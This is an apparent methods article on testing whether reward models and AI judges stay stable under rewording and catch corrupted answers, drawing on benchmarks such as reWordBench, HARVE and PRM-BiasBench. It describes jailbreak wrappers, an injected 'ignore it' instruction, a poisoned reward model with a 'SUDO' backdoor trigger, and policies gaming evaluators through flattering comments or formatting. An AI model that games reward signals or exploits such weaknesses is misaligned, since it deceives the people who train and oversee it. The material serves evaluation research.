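Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and x′ and y′ for the versions after the change. Invariance of score means that the evaluator gives both versions nearly the same score:

r(x′, y′) ≈ r(x, y)

Invariance of ranking concerns a pair of responses, and means that the same one wins before and after the change:

r(x′, chosen′) > r(x′, rejected′) exactly when r(x, chosen) > r(x, rejected)

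Few changes leave a text exactly as good as it was. For example, one of reWordBench's changes puts ten quotation marks on each side of a response. The meaning is the same, but the response looks worse, so a slightly lower score would be fair. If both responses get the quotation marks, they look equally bad, and the better one should still score higher. The developers therefore mainly check whether the ranking stays the same, rather than the scores.

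This choice makes the test less useful for detecting over-optimisation, because a ranking test misses any score shift that the two responses share. Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, and a new wording adds 1.2 to both. The scores become 2.7 and 1.7, so the ranking stays the same. But the rejected response in its new wording (1.7) now beats the chosen response in its old wording (1.5). Best-of-n would pick the worse answer, and a policy in training could gain more reward from the new wording than from better content.

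The developers also looked at the raw scores and found that some changes moved them a great deal while hardly affecting accuracy, so they regard their accuracy results as a lower bound on the problem. A tester can catch such shifts by keeping all four scores for each pair (both responses, before and after the change) and comparing each response's scores across versions, as well as the two responses within each version.

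### Choosing texts and changes

The test should use texts that can be reworded without making them worse. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, made paraphrased, French and Spanish versions of 200 pairs of chat responses. They first removed every prompt that contained "translate" or "translation", because translating the answer to a translation task can produce nonsense. reWordBench leaves mathematics and code out of its paraphrases. Prompts that ask for an exact phrase, a fixed number of words or a particular tone are also poor candidates.

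reWordBench has 28 kinds of change, which its developers call transformations and sort into three groups:

- **Controlled** (nine): fixed templates add or rearrange material around the original text. One example appends "and true is true" or "and false is not true" five times.
- **Naturalistic** (ten): these imitate the noise of real use, such as typos, speech-recognition errors and paraphrases. One example replaces Latin letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which a reader can't tell apart.
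- **Domain-targeted** (nine): these apply only to code, mathematics or safety items. One example shortens the variable names in a Python program and strips out the spare spaces.

Some of the 28 changes are not strictly rewordings. In the safety items, four changes wrap a harmful request in a "jailbreak", a long prompt designed to get a model to comply. These change the prompt's meaning and preserve only the ranking, since refusing is still the better response. Another change quotes the chosen response in the prompt and tells the model to ignore it. Whether this preserves the ranking is debatable, because a person might reasonably mark the chosen response down for repeating, word for word, what the user asked the model to ignore, which the rejected response does not do.

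Two more changes encode the prompt with a simple cipher, one shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet and the other 2. An evaluator that cannot decode the prompt cannot tell what the responses should answer, so a failure on these changes mostly shows that it could not read the prompt.

The most useful changes for testing over-optimisation are those a policy could make itself. A policy controls its response but not the user's prompt. It can learn to use other words, put its answer in a box, add comments to its code or end with a stock phrase, but it can't put the question into cipher. The main test should therefore reword only the responses. reWordBench's paraphrases change both the prompt and the response, so their results mix the effects of the two changes.

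### Generating the rewordings

Template-based changes are the easiest to generate and to check, because checking the template once covers every item. The template does still need checking. For its cipher that shifts each letter by two places, reWordBench prints an example that describes the shift as 13 places. If the test prompts contained the same mistake, they gave the evaluators the wrong key.

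Paraphrases usually come from a language model, and the instructions it gets affect the test. reWordBench told Llama-3-70B-Instruct to keep the style and keep the meaning exactly the same. Razin and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to overlap with the original wording as little as possible. Their instruction tests more strictly whether an evaluator depends on particular words, but it also gives the paraphrasing model more freedom to change the style. reWordBench also produces paraphrases by translating a text into Spanish and back five times, which avoids a chatbot's writing habits but tends to produce clumsier English.

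A paraphrasing model can spoil the test without changing any facts, for example by changing the quality of the writing. In many chat pairs, the rejected response lost because it was badly written. If a strong model rewrites both responses, it removes the bad writing, and the two may become equally good. The test would then wrongly count a change in the evaluator's preference as a mistake. The only sure remedy is to have people compare the paraphrased pairs.

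Length is easier to check. In one reWordBench example, the task is to name two animal species that live in the ocean. When paraphrased, the chosen answer changes from "Dolphin and shark" to "Shark and dolphin", which is still three words. The rejected answer grows from 8 words to 14, because "Common ocean animals include" becomes a longer phrase about the ocean being home to a variety of creatures. An evaluator that favours longer answers, as the summary reward model of Stiennon and colleagues seemed to, would now give the rejected answer a higher score. A tester can discard paraphrases whose length differs from the original's by more than, say, 10%, or report their results separately.

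Paraphrasing can also change the tone of a reply. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives the example of a paraphrased reply to someone who says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The original gently suggests that alcohol helps the person calm down. The paraphrase begins with "Wow" and calls alcohol their "go-to". The advice is about the same, but some people would find the new version flippant and score it lower.

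Finally, the paraphrasing model may write in a style that the evaluator favours. He and colleagues found this bias in older metrics, which gave higher scores to text from systems built on their own base model. Eight of the ten evaluators in reWordBench are built on Llama 3 models, and a Llama 3 model wrote the paraphrases. If the evaluators favoured its style, the scores of both responses would rise together, and a ranking test would hide most of the effect. The results show no obvious sign of favouritism. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 8 and 15 points for the two evaluators built on other models, and by 10 to 16 points for five of those built on Llama 3, but two evaluators are too few to rule it out.

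Using paraphrasing models from different families helps to separate the effect of new wording on an evaluator's scores from any bias towards one model's style. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a detector trained to spot GPT-4o's preference-flipping rewrites was about 95% accurate on GPT-4o's rewrites but only 73% on Claude's, so each model's rewrites probably have distinctive features. Another control is to ask one model for two different paraphrases of each response and compare their scores. Both paraphrases have that model's style, so a difference in score is more likely to come from the wording.

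### Auditing the rewordings

The validity audit checks that the reworded texts still mean what the originals meant. The method that takes the least effort is a similarity threshold. reWordBench applies one to three of its naturalistic changes: repeated translation, conversion to speech and back, and deletion of a random word. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a model, turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how alike the texts are, with 1 as the maximum. If the cosine is below 0.7, the program tries again, up to ten times, and leaves the item out if every attempt fails.

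A threshold like this catches texts that no longer resemble the original, but it misses small errors. In reWordBench's examples, converting text to speech and back turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark" and, in the rejected answer, "sharks" into "sharps". Similarity also measures topic more than truth, so the threshold could miss a swap of "increased" for "decreased", as ROUGE-L did.

Checking entailment in both directions is stricter. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "The bridge opened in 1932" entails "The bridge opened in the 1930s", but the second does not entail the first, so replacing the first with the second loses information. If the rewording entails the original but the original does not entail the rewording, the rewording has added something. Two texts make the same claims only if each entails the other. A tester can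 run the check with a model trained to recognise entailment, ideally sentence by sentence for long responses. The method works only for claims, so it is of little use for a poem, a question or an apology, and it would not detect the "Wow".

People catch more than either method, but a tester can rarely have them read everything. Razin and colleagues read a random sample of 40 of their paraphrases and judged 39 valid. They then gave GPT-5 mini all 400 paraphrased responses together with the originals, and it marked 9 (2.25%) as potentially invalid.

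The two rates are reassuringly close, but the human sample is small. One error in 40 is compatible with a true error rate from about 0.1% to 13% (a 95% confidence interval). The one bad paraphrase that the researchers found by hand failed because the prompt had a single correct answer, such as the name of a particular country, and the reworded response no longer gave it. GPT-5 mini, which did the automatic check, was given only the two responses and not the prompt, so it could not easily detect errors of this kind. GPT-4.1 also wrote the paraphrases without the prompt. Showing the prompt to both models would cost very little.

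An audit also lets the tester work out how much of a result bad paraphrases could explain. In this experiment, the standard reward models' accuracy fell by 6.5 points, or 13 of the 200 pairs. In the worst case, the nine flagged responses belonged to nine different pairs and each turned a right answer into a wrong one, which would explain 4.5 of those points and leave 2 unexplained. With an error rate of 13%, bad paraphrases could explain the entire fall. A simpler method is to drop the flagged pairs and recalculate, although this doesn't correct for errors that the audit missed.

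reWordBench's audit of its paraphrases was lighter. Its developers say that the paraphrases looked reasonable in small manual checks, but they give no error rate.

### Scoring

reWordBench reports the fall in accuracy after each change. This number is easy to read, but it can hide preference flips, because flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. Suppose an evaluator ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly. After a change, it gets 15 of those wrong and 5 of the other 10 right. Accuracy falls by 10 points, although 20 preferences flipped.

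Because flips from wrong to right offset flips from right to wrong, an unstable evaluator can look improved. When the developers added the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs in the coding items, the accuracy of one reward model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, rose from 70% to 91%. Comments do not affect how a program runs, so none of the model's preferences should have changed, but at least a fifth did. It is better to report the number of flips in each direction alongside accuracy.

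Each text can also have several rewordings. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) does this for reward models that judge from images how far a robot has got with a task. The robot's attempt stays the same, and only the wording of its goal changes. The benchmark reports two rates:

- The flip rate is how often a paraphrase changes the judgement that the model made with the original wording.
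- The score crossing rate is the share of attempts for which at least one wording gets a score that means failure and at least one gets a score that means success.

One advantage of the score crossing rate is that no wording counts as the correct one. But a single odd score is enough to cause a crossing, so adding paraphrases can raise the rate but never lower it. Results are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of wordings. The flip rate is an average, so it does not grow in this way. The benchmark also reports the average error of the scores, because stable scores can still be wrong.

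### What reWordBench found

The developers tested ten evaluators that were near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven were ordinary reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. The other three, with 8 or 70 billion, were generative models that read both responses and chose one. All ten are now old, but the pattern of their failures is still instructive. The table gives some results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of the ordinary reward models.

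| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91% | 92% |
| One word deleted at random | 91% | 89% |
| Paraphrase | 91% | 75% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes | 90% | 59% |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95% | 73% |
| "# bad" on every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| "# bad" on the chosen program, "# good" on the rejected one | 93% | 22% |

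The size of the drop in accuracy has little to do with how noticeable the change is to a reader. Deleting a word can change the meaning of a sentence, but it lowered the model's accuracy by only two points, while lookalike letters, which a person would not notice, lowered it by 31. The last two rows show that it also matters whether both responses get the same treatment. Accuracy did not change when both programs had the comment "# bad", but it fell far below chance when the worse program had a flattering comment and the better one had an insulting comment. Training can reward a policy for flattering its own work, so one-sided changes are closer to what an evaluator faces in training.

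The format swap revealed a flaw in the original benchmark as well as in the evaluators. In RewardBench's mathematics items, every chosen solution gives its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every rejected solution gives it under the heading "# Answer". A program that simply picked the solution with the box would have scored 100%. reWordBench gives each solution the other one's format, so the same program would score 0%.

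The Skywork model fell from just over 95% to 73%. Format had therefore decided whether it was right in more than a fifth of the items, though it judged mostly by something else. Across the evaluators, the raw scores of the chosen solutions fell after the swap, and those of the rejected solutions rose. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on average, so the Skywork result is the extreme case. One evaluator, internlm2-20b-reward, went from 94% to 95%, which suggests that its original score did not depend on format. The two models' scores before the swap could not have shown which one was judging the mathematics and which was relying partly on the box.

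The same problem could arise in any set of pairs where the better and worse responses come from different sources. Before rewording anything, a tester should look for features that separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones, such as format, length or an opening phrase, and then remove or swap those features.

The developers also found that the best of the seven ordinary reward models on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. They conclude that RewardBench may not rank reward models reliably. That is probably right, but the count of 18 is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the seven had an accuracy of 92% on the full set of original items and a fourth had 91%, so even a small disturbance could change the leader. The larger gaps between models after the changes are stronger evidence. For example, when the prompt quoted the chosen response and told the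 model to ignore it, two models that had both started at 92% fell to 83% and 58%.

Some failures were specific to one evaluator. A jailbreak that casts the assistant as an amoral character in a story cut the accuracy of one 70-billion-parameter generative evaluator from 91% to 8%, so it nearly always preferred the harmful response. A smaller generative evaluator's accuracy rose from 91% to 96% on the same items. An average over many kinds of change would have hidden both results. reWordBench also trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, which made them more stable under other changes too.

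### How the score is calculated matters too

Razin and colleagues made their paraphrases to compare two ways of turning a language model into a reward model. An explicit reward model, the usual kind, calculates the score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. An implicit reward model has no separate output for the score. It compares the probability of the response under the trained model with its probability under the model before training:

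score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

Here β is a fixed positive number. In one experiment, the researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. Both reached 100% accuracy on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit models fell to about 2%, which means they almost always preferred disagreement.

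This happens because the probabilities of all possible next words at each point in a text add up to 1. Training that makes one expression of agreement more likely must therefore make other words less likely, including words with the same meaning that would fit in the same place. Both kinds of model would have scored perfectly on an accuracy test that used the original wordings.

The contrast was much weaker on real chat data. Explicit models fell from 75.2% to 68.7% on the paraphrased pairs, and implicit models from 64.6% to 57.9%. The two kinds lost almost the same number of points, but Razin and colleagues call the implicit models less robust because their accuracy was lower after the change. When the responses were in French, the explicit models lost more (10.7 points against 3.0). A tester should report both the accuracy that remains and the accuracy lost, because the choice of measure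 can change which model looks better.

### Reversal rates for newer reward models

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests newer models, including two from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and reports much higher failure rates. The researchers used pairs from a dataset about harmlessness and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The reversal rate is the share of correctly ranked pairs for which a paraphrase reversed the model's preference.

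| Reward model | Harmlessness: accuracy before | Harmlessness: reversal rate | TruthfulQA: accuracy before | TruthfulQA: reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 28.4% | 63.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 28.4% | 64.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 14.4% | 60.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 63.6% | 27.7% |

These figures measure how often a targeted search found a rewording that flipped a preference, not the chance that an ordinary paraphrase would flip it. The researchers used the reward model to find the five places in each response where its score was most sensitive, and had GPT-4o rewrite those places. If the preference held, they repeated the procedure on the new text, up to 15 times, and stopped as soon as the preference flipped.

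Stopping at the first success inflates the rate considerably. If each round had a 3.5% chance of flipping the preference, independently of the others, 15 rounds would flip it in 41% of cases, which is the figure for the larger Skywork model. Real rounds are not independent, because the edits build up, but the calculation shows how a modest weakness in each round can produce a high overall rate. GPT-4o also had no instructions about which way to push the scores. The scores could drift until they crossed, which is most likely when the two responses start with nearly equal scores.

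The researchers kept only pairs that the model had ranked correctly, so it is unknown how many wrong preferences the same treatment would have corrected. The larger Skywork model's 586 reversals amount to 25% of all 2,312 harmlessness pairs.

The TruthfulQA figures are even less reliable. Both Skywork models agreed with the labels on only 28% of pairs, far worse than guessing, so the reversal rates describe an unusual minority of pairs. Labelling errors may be part of the reason. The researchers took the dataset's "best answer" as the better response, and treated a model's answer as the worse one if it scored below 0.5 on BLEURT. A correct answer could therefore be labelled as worse because its wording differed from the reference.

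The paper reports no validity audit either. Meaning and tone can easily drift over as many as 15 rounds of rewriting, and the "Wow" reply comes from this set, so some of the reversals may be fair judgements of a changed text. The results do show that a persistent search can often find a rewrite that reverses the preference of a strong recent reward model. This is relevant to over-optimisation because a policy in training also searches, though for a higher score rather than a reversal. To estimate how often ordinary rewording flips a preference, a tester would fix the number of paraphrases in advance, include the pairs the model got wrong before rewording, and count every result.

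A model can have a low reversal rate under paraphrasing and still be easily reversed by another change to the prompt. The makers of the poisoned model in the last row planted a backdoor by corrupting 10% of its training data. On the harmlessness pairs, it had the lowest reversal rate of the four models under paraphrasing, but adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct preferences.

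## Building a test of corruption

A corruption test follows the same steps as a rewording test. The tester has to damage the content of a text and leave everything else alone, which is harder than just making the text worse.

An evaluator that responded only to fluency would pass a corruption test built by shuffling words. For example, shuffling a few words of "The train leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes, so it arrives at 15:45" might give "The train at 14:10 leaves and takes minutes 95, so it at 15:45 arrives", which is clumsy but still correct. The evaluator would mark this version down, as the test requires. If 15:45 were changed to 15:35 instead, the sentence would be wrong but still fluent, and the evaluator would miss the error.

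The corruption should damage an answer's content enough that a competent reader would rate it lower, while keeping its length, tone and layout similar. If the damaged answers are shorter, an evaluator that simply favours long answers will pass the test.

### Controlling the damage

*HARVE* takes its good and "hacked" responses from RewardHackBench, a dataset of 1,203 matched pairs in 13 subcategories. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and the good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to include one type of flaw, and three law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older benchmark about following instructions.

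The review protocol is useful for corruption tests in general. The damaged answer must contain the intended flaw and no unrelated ones. It must match the good answer in length, structure, tone and detail, and it must not be obviously worse for a superficial reason such as bad grammar. Reviewers could accept a pair, reject it, or ask for the smallest edits that would fix it. In the finished legal pairs, the damaged answers had on average 1.01 times as many words as the good ones.

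A tester should measure length with the evaluator's own tokeniser, because language models process text as tokens, and two answers with the same word count can differ in tokens. In a set of 18 pairs about made-up sources, the damaged answers were about 44 tokens longer on average, and only one pair differed by five tokens or fewer. Invented citations are full of numbers and abbreviations, which probably break into many tokens.

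A damaged answer can contain a second, unintended flaw. In one of the example pairs, a tenant with mould and unreliable heating asks about defences, remedies and procedural steps. The damaged answer cites an invented court case, as intended, but it also leaves out the advice to file a response with the court on time and attend the hearings. An evaluator might prefer the good answer because of the missing advice, without reacting to the invented case.

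Some corruptions unavoidably change the length or wording of a text. The tester can then make a harmless edit of the same size to the original text and compare the two drops in score. For example, if deleting a necessary step lowers the score by 0.4 and deleting a redundant sentence of the same length lowers it by 0.3, only about 0.1 of the first drop is due to the missing step.

The tester should also write down the expected result before running the test. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing AI judges, specifies where each type of edit applies, how the verdict should change and how to validate the edited text. Recording this in advance prevents anyone from deciding afterwards that a surprising score was the right one.

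### The main kinds of damage

The examples below all use one problem: "Pens cost £3 each, with 20% off the whole order if it is for more than 10 pens. What do 15 pens cost?" The correct solution is: "15 pens cost 15 × £3 = £45. The order is for more than 10 pens, so the discount is 20% of £45, or £9. The total is £36."

| Kind of damage | Example | What a reader must check |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | "...20% of £45, or £8. The total is £37." | The arithmetic |
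| False premise | "The discount applies only after the tenth pen, so it is 20% of £15, or £3. The total is £42." | The terms in the question |
| Missing step | "15 pens cost 15 × £3 = £45. The total is £36." | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Answer to a different question | The correct solution, in reply to a question about pens at £4 each | Whether the solution fits the question |
| Removed question | The correct solution, with no question | Nothing in the solution is wrong |

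If the tester changes £9 to £8 but leaves the total at £36, the solution contradicts itself, and an evaluator could notice that without working out the percentage. If the tester carries the wrong number through to the total, as in the table, the evaluator can find the error only by working out the percentage. It is best to report results for the two versions separately.

A false premise matters only if the rest of the solution depends on it. In a problem about buying pens, a remark that the shop presumably has enough in stock is an unsupported assumption, but it is harmless because the solution doesn't rely on it.

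Whether a missing step counts as damage depends on the reader. A teacher marking homework would want to see the discount, while a colleague might not mind skipping it. The instructions to the evaluator have to specify in advance whether the step is required, or the people who check the test have to decide this in advance.

Putting the response under a different question gives the tightest control, because the response stays exactly the same. Removing the question also leaves the response unchanged, but this isn't really damage, because the solution is as good as before and the evaluator only has less to check it against. A reader could still verify the arithmetic but not the price of the pens, so it isn't obvious how far the score should fall. Removing the question is still useful for diagnosing whether the score depends on it.

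### Polished but wrong answers

Results from *HARVE* show how much the kind of damage matters. For each flaw, the table gives how often the worst and best of the eight reward models scored the good answer above the damaged one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Flaw in the damaged answer | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof placed on the wrong party | 87% | 100% |
| One element of a legal test left out | 46% | 79% |
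| Warranted caveats removed | 21% | 77% |
| Invented sources added | 34% | 98% |
| Answer to a similar but different prompt (LLMBar) | 45% | 90% |
| Confident factual errors (LLMBar) | 62% | 81% |

Six of the eight models were right about every misplaced burden of proof, but none scored above 79% when an element of a legal test was missing. Length can't explain the difference, since the damaged answers in both groups were on average within 1% of the length of the good ones. The models probably did worse on omissions because a misplaced burden leaves a false statement in the text, while noticing an omission requires knowing the full legal test. A tester who plants only false statements would therefore overestimate the models' accuracy.

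Each legal row is based on only 60 to 70 test pairs, so a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The gap between misplaced burdens and missing elements is much larger than that, but many of the gaps between models are not.

One of the 13 subcategories would fit better in a rewording test. Its "hacked" answers use heavier legal language but keep the original conclusion. Readers may well dislike the style, but the content is not damaged, so an evaluator that gives both versions the same score hasn't missed a corruption. The dataset's overall averages combine results from this subcategory with results from real corruptions.

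### PRM-BiasBench

*Reward Under Attack* combines rewordings and corruptions in PRM-BiasBench, a benchmark for process reward models. The researchers used GPT-4o to produce four kinds of rewording and four kinds of corruption from ProcessBench, a collection of worked mathematics solutions in which people had marked the errors. Only one of the corruptions, an invented assumption, changes the solution. The other three change the numbers in the question, replace the question with an unrelated one, or remove it. The table shows the average score shift for two models whose scores run from 0 to 1.

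| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Changed numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording hardly moved the scores of either model. Invented assumptions and changed numbers lowered both, and Qwen's scores fell much further than Skywork's.

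This doesn't necessarily make Qwen the better evaluator, because the two models' scores mean different things. Qwen's developers trained it to find the first wrong step, and the researchers used its lowest step score as the solution's score. Skywork estimates the chance that a solution will succeed. For this model, the researchers used the score for the last step. In the paper's example of an invented assumption, GPT-4o added a remark that two numbers are both greater than 20. If no later step depends on the remark, the final answer may still be right despite the faulty step, so a small fall in Skywork's score would be reasonable.

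The starting scores also matter, but the summary table gives only the shifts. Qwen's scores fell by 0.85 on average, so they must have averaged at least 0.85 beforehand. Skywork's fall of 0.45 could be from 0.9 to 0.45, or from 0.5 to 0.05, which is close to the lowest possible score.

An average can also hide the cases that an evaluator misses. Qwen's score shifts for invented assumptions reportedly have a sharp peak at −1, with many others near 0. If every score had either fallen by 1 or stayed the same, an average shift of −0.78 would mean that Qwen missed the damage in 22% of solutions.

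The paper's results for unrelated questions are inconsistent. According to the main text, Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with shifts that peak around −0.8, while Qwen mostly fails to react. In the summary table, however, Qwen's scores fall further than Skywork's. The table gives Skywork's shifts an average of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of them could be −0.8 or lower, and the text and the table can't both be right. Skywork's average and standard deviation are also identical for unrelated and removed questions, which may point to a copying error. A figure caption also says that Qwen misses invented assumptions, despite the −0.78 in the table. The code and data are public, so someone could rerun the test to resolve these contradictions. Until then, the paper can't be used to judge which of the two models is better at noticing a mismatched question.

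The validity audit could miss faulty edits because GPT-4o checked its own edits and the researchers then read only the pairs whose scores had shifted by more than 0.5. If an invented assumption did no real harm, the score would probably stay about the same, so nobody would read the pair and it would count as a failure to detect damage. For rewordings, the audit favours the models because it can remove a faulty rewording that caused a large shift but not one that caused a small shift, which makes the scores look more stable than they are. It would be better for other testers to review a random sample of pairs without knowing the scores.

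The researchers conclude that current process reward models detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. The static results don't support such a strong claim about Qwen, because its scores fell by 0.78 on average when a fluent solution contained an invented assumption. The claim depends more on the paper's training runs.

### Swapping the prompt

Pairing a response with an unrelated question makes an easy test, because almost any word in the response could reveal the mismatch. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the test harder in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* by pairing prompts that look alike but need different answers. One prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the other asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). They found such pairs automatically in four datasets by keeping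 prompts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9.

The researchers then ran the test in two directions with reward models built on LLaMA-7B. When only the response changed, the models gave the matching response the higher score in 53.6% of cases. When only the prompt changed, they gave the matching prompt the higher score in 49.4%, which is no better than guessing. Three of the researchers, deciding by majority vote on 100 examples, scored 82.8% and 81.7%. They got nearly one in five wrong, which suggests that some pairs had no clearly wrong answer. In one pair, both prompts are tweets about the same quarterback being the first one picked, and a paraphrase of either tweet would almost work as a paraphrase of the other.

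The 49.4% is also less damning than it looks, because a reward model can fail this test even if it ranks the answers to each question correctly. Training compares only responses to the same prompt, so the arbitrary offset in the model's scores can differ from prompt to prompt (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026, *Poolwise*). Suppose the cyan answer scores 2 under the subtractive question and 1 under the additive one. If the model also added 3 to every answer to the additive question, the cyan answer would score 4 there and the model would fail the test.

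A tester can remove these offsets by using all four scores. With A and B for the prompts, and a and b for their matching responses:

match = [r(A, a) − r(A, b)] + [r(B, b) − r(B, a)]

A constant added to all of A's scores cancels out in the first bracket, and one added to all of B's cancels out in the second. A general preference for one of the responses, such as the longer one, cancels out between the brackets. A positive result means the score depends on whether the prompt and response belong together.

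The offsets can't explain the 53.6%, because that test kept the prompt fixed. But it used small reward models from 2023. Some of the newer models in *HARVE* do much better on answers to a similar prompt, although those pairs are also in RewardBench, which developers may have had in mind.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski score each response under several wrong prompts, a generic instruction and three paraphrases of its own prompt. The paraphrases serve as a control. If a paraphrase lowers the score as much as a wrong prompt does, the evaluator is probably reacting to unfamiliar wording rather than to a mismatch between prompt and response.

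### Removing the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions to each of many mathematics problems and measured how far a small Skywork process reward model's scores moved, up or down, when they changed the input. Removing the question moved the scores least. Swapping in another question moved them more, and putting random numbers into the original question moved them most. They conclude that reward models' scores depend mainly on whether a solution is consistent, and little on whether it solves the problem.

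They also ran best-of-n with part of the reward model's input missing or wrong, as in the altered inputs above, and measured how often the chosen solution was correct. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks for two of their combinations of policy and reward model.

| What the reward model saw | Qwen2.5-Math 7B policy, Skywork 1.5B reward model, n = 16 | Llama-3.2 1B policy, Llama-3.1 8B reward model, n = 8 |
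|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Last half of the steps missing | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Another question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

With the Qwen policy, removing the question reduced the gain from the reward model by only 0.4 points, but the whole gain was only 2.1 points, so no corruption could have reduced it much. The Llama policy left more room for improvement, and there removing the question removed 3 of the 10.4 points gained, as much as removing half of the solution did. The finding that questions matter little therefore fits the Skywork model but not the Llama one. With the wrong question, the Llama reward model did slightly worse than no reward model, so it clearly uses the question when it has one.

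All the candidate solutions were attempts at the right problem, so the experiment can't show whether a reward model would reject a well-written solution to a different one. A policy might learn to produce such solutions. A tester could check for this by adding one to the candidates and measuring how often the evaluator picks it.

### Graded damage

The tester makes several versions of each text to check that the score keeps falling as errors are added. Each version should keep the errors of the previous one and add another. Otherwise, a version with two trivial errors might be better than a version with one serious error.

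The scores for an original and three damaged versions should then satisfy r₀ > r₁ > r₂ > r₃. The summary researchers compared average scores for their planted errors. Checking the order for each text is stricter, because averages over many texts can fall steadily even if the order is wrong for a large share of them. Random scores would put the four versions in the right order for only 1 text in 24, or about 4%.

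For process reward models, the result also depends on how the step scores are combined. Suppose a solution's three steps score 0.95, 0.2 and 0.9, where the second score is low because that step contains an error. If an added error lowers the third step's score to 0.3, the product of the scores falls from 0.17 to 0.06. But the minimum is still 0.2, so a model that uses the minimum, as Qwen's does in PRM-BiasBench, gives the worse solution the same score. A policy trained on the minimum would get no extra reward for fixing the third step until it had fixed the second.

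The tester can also grade the damage by how serious a single error is. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) rates errors in factual answers from 0 to 4 in half-point steps and describes each of the nine levels. An error rated 0.5, for example, would not mislead a careful reader. In a pilot study, human raters reliably distinguished only six of the levels, and they used four of the half-point levels less often than the others. It would be unfair to penalise an evaluator for confusing levels that people also confuse, so four or five levels of damage are probably enough for most tests.

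### When no single change is clearly worse

Readers may disagree about whether a harsher ending makes a story better or worse. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool for testing AI judges. One of its tests asks a model to rewrite a response so that it clearly breaks the grading rules but keeps its topic and structure. They used this test on responses with yes-or-no labels but not on student essays, which graders mark from 1 to 6.

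Even an open-ended prompt usually sets some requirement, and the tester can corrupt a response by violating that requirement. If a user asks what to give a friend who doesn't drink, recommending a bottle of wine is a mistake whatever the reader's taste. If the user wants a story told by the younger sister, the corrupted version can switch to the older sister as narrator halfway through. The tester can also pair a good response with a different prompt. A fine wedding toast is a bad reply to a request for a eulogy, and the tester can tell without judging the prose.

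Removing caveats is a realistic way to damage advice, and the results from *HARVE* suggest that reward models often miss it. However, many chatbot answers contain unnecessary caveats, and deleting those would improve the answer. So someone who knows the subject has to confirm that a caveat was warranted before its removal counts as damage.

Other edits need a panel of readers who compare the two versions without knowing which is the original. The tester keeps only the edits that nearly everyone considers worse. If five readers had no preference and chose at random, all five would pick the original in 1 case out of 32, so requiring a unanimous vote would let through about 3% of neutral edits. The tester should also report how many edits the panel rejected, because the test covers only the clear cases and the evaluator may do worse on subtler ones.

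Another approach uses whole responses from a source known to be worse, instead of edited ones. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) trained a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it wrote the kind of response people had rejected. At each point in the text, they took the policy's most likely next tokens and chose the one with the best combination of likelihood and reward. This produced bad responses with high scores. They then used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that the responses were still bad. Their data concerned safety, where a harmful reply is fairly easy to recognise. With fiction, the check would probably need human readers.

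Dev and colleagues asked one model to write new texts for each level of a grading scale and a second model to confirm each text's level. This works for essays, but an AI judge that resembles the second model may agree with it for the wrong reasons. Dev and colleagues also let people review the texts, which mattered most for long, complicated ones. When a model tried to damage 16 transcripts of AI agents, the reviewers had to change at least one message in 14 of them.

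The tester can also weaken the system that writes the responses. *GAUGE* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a customer-service agent in 12 configurations, all with the same prompt. Some had crippling settings, such as an output limit that cut off messages midway. An automatic check of task completion gave the crippled versions an average of 0.05 and the others 0.65, so the difference in quality didn't depend on anyone's opinion. A truncated conversation is also shorter and visibly broken, and an evaluator could mark it down for that alone, so ranking the crippled agents last is only a minimum requirement.

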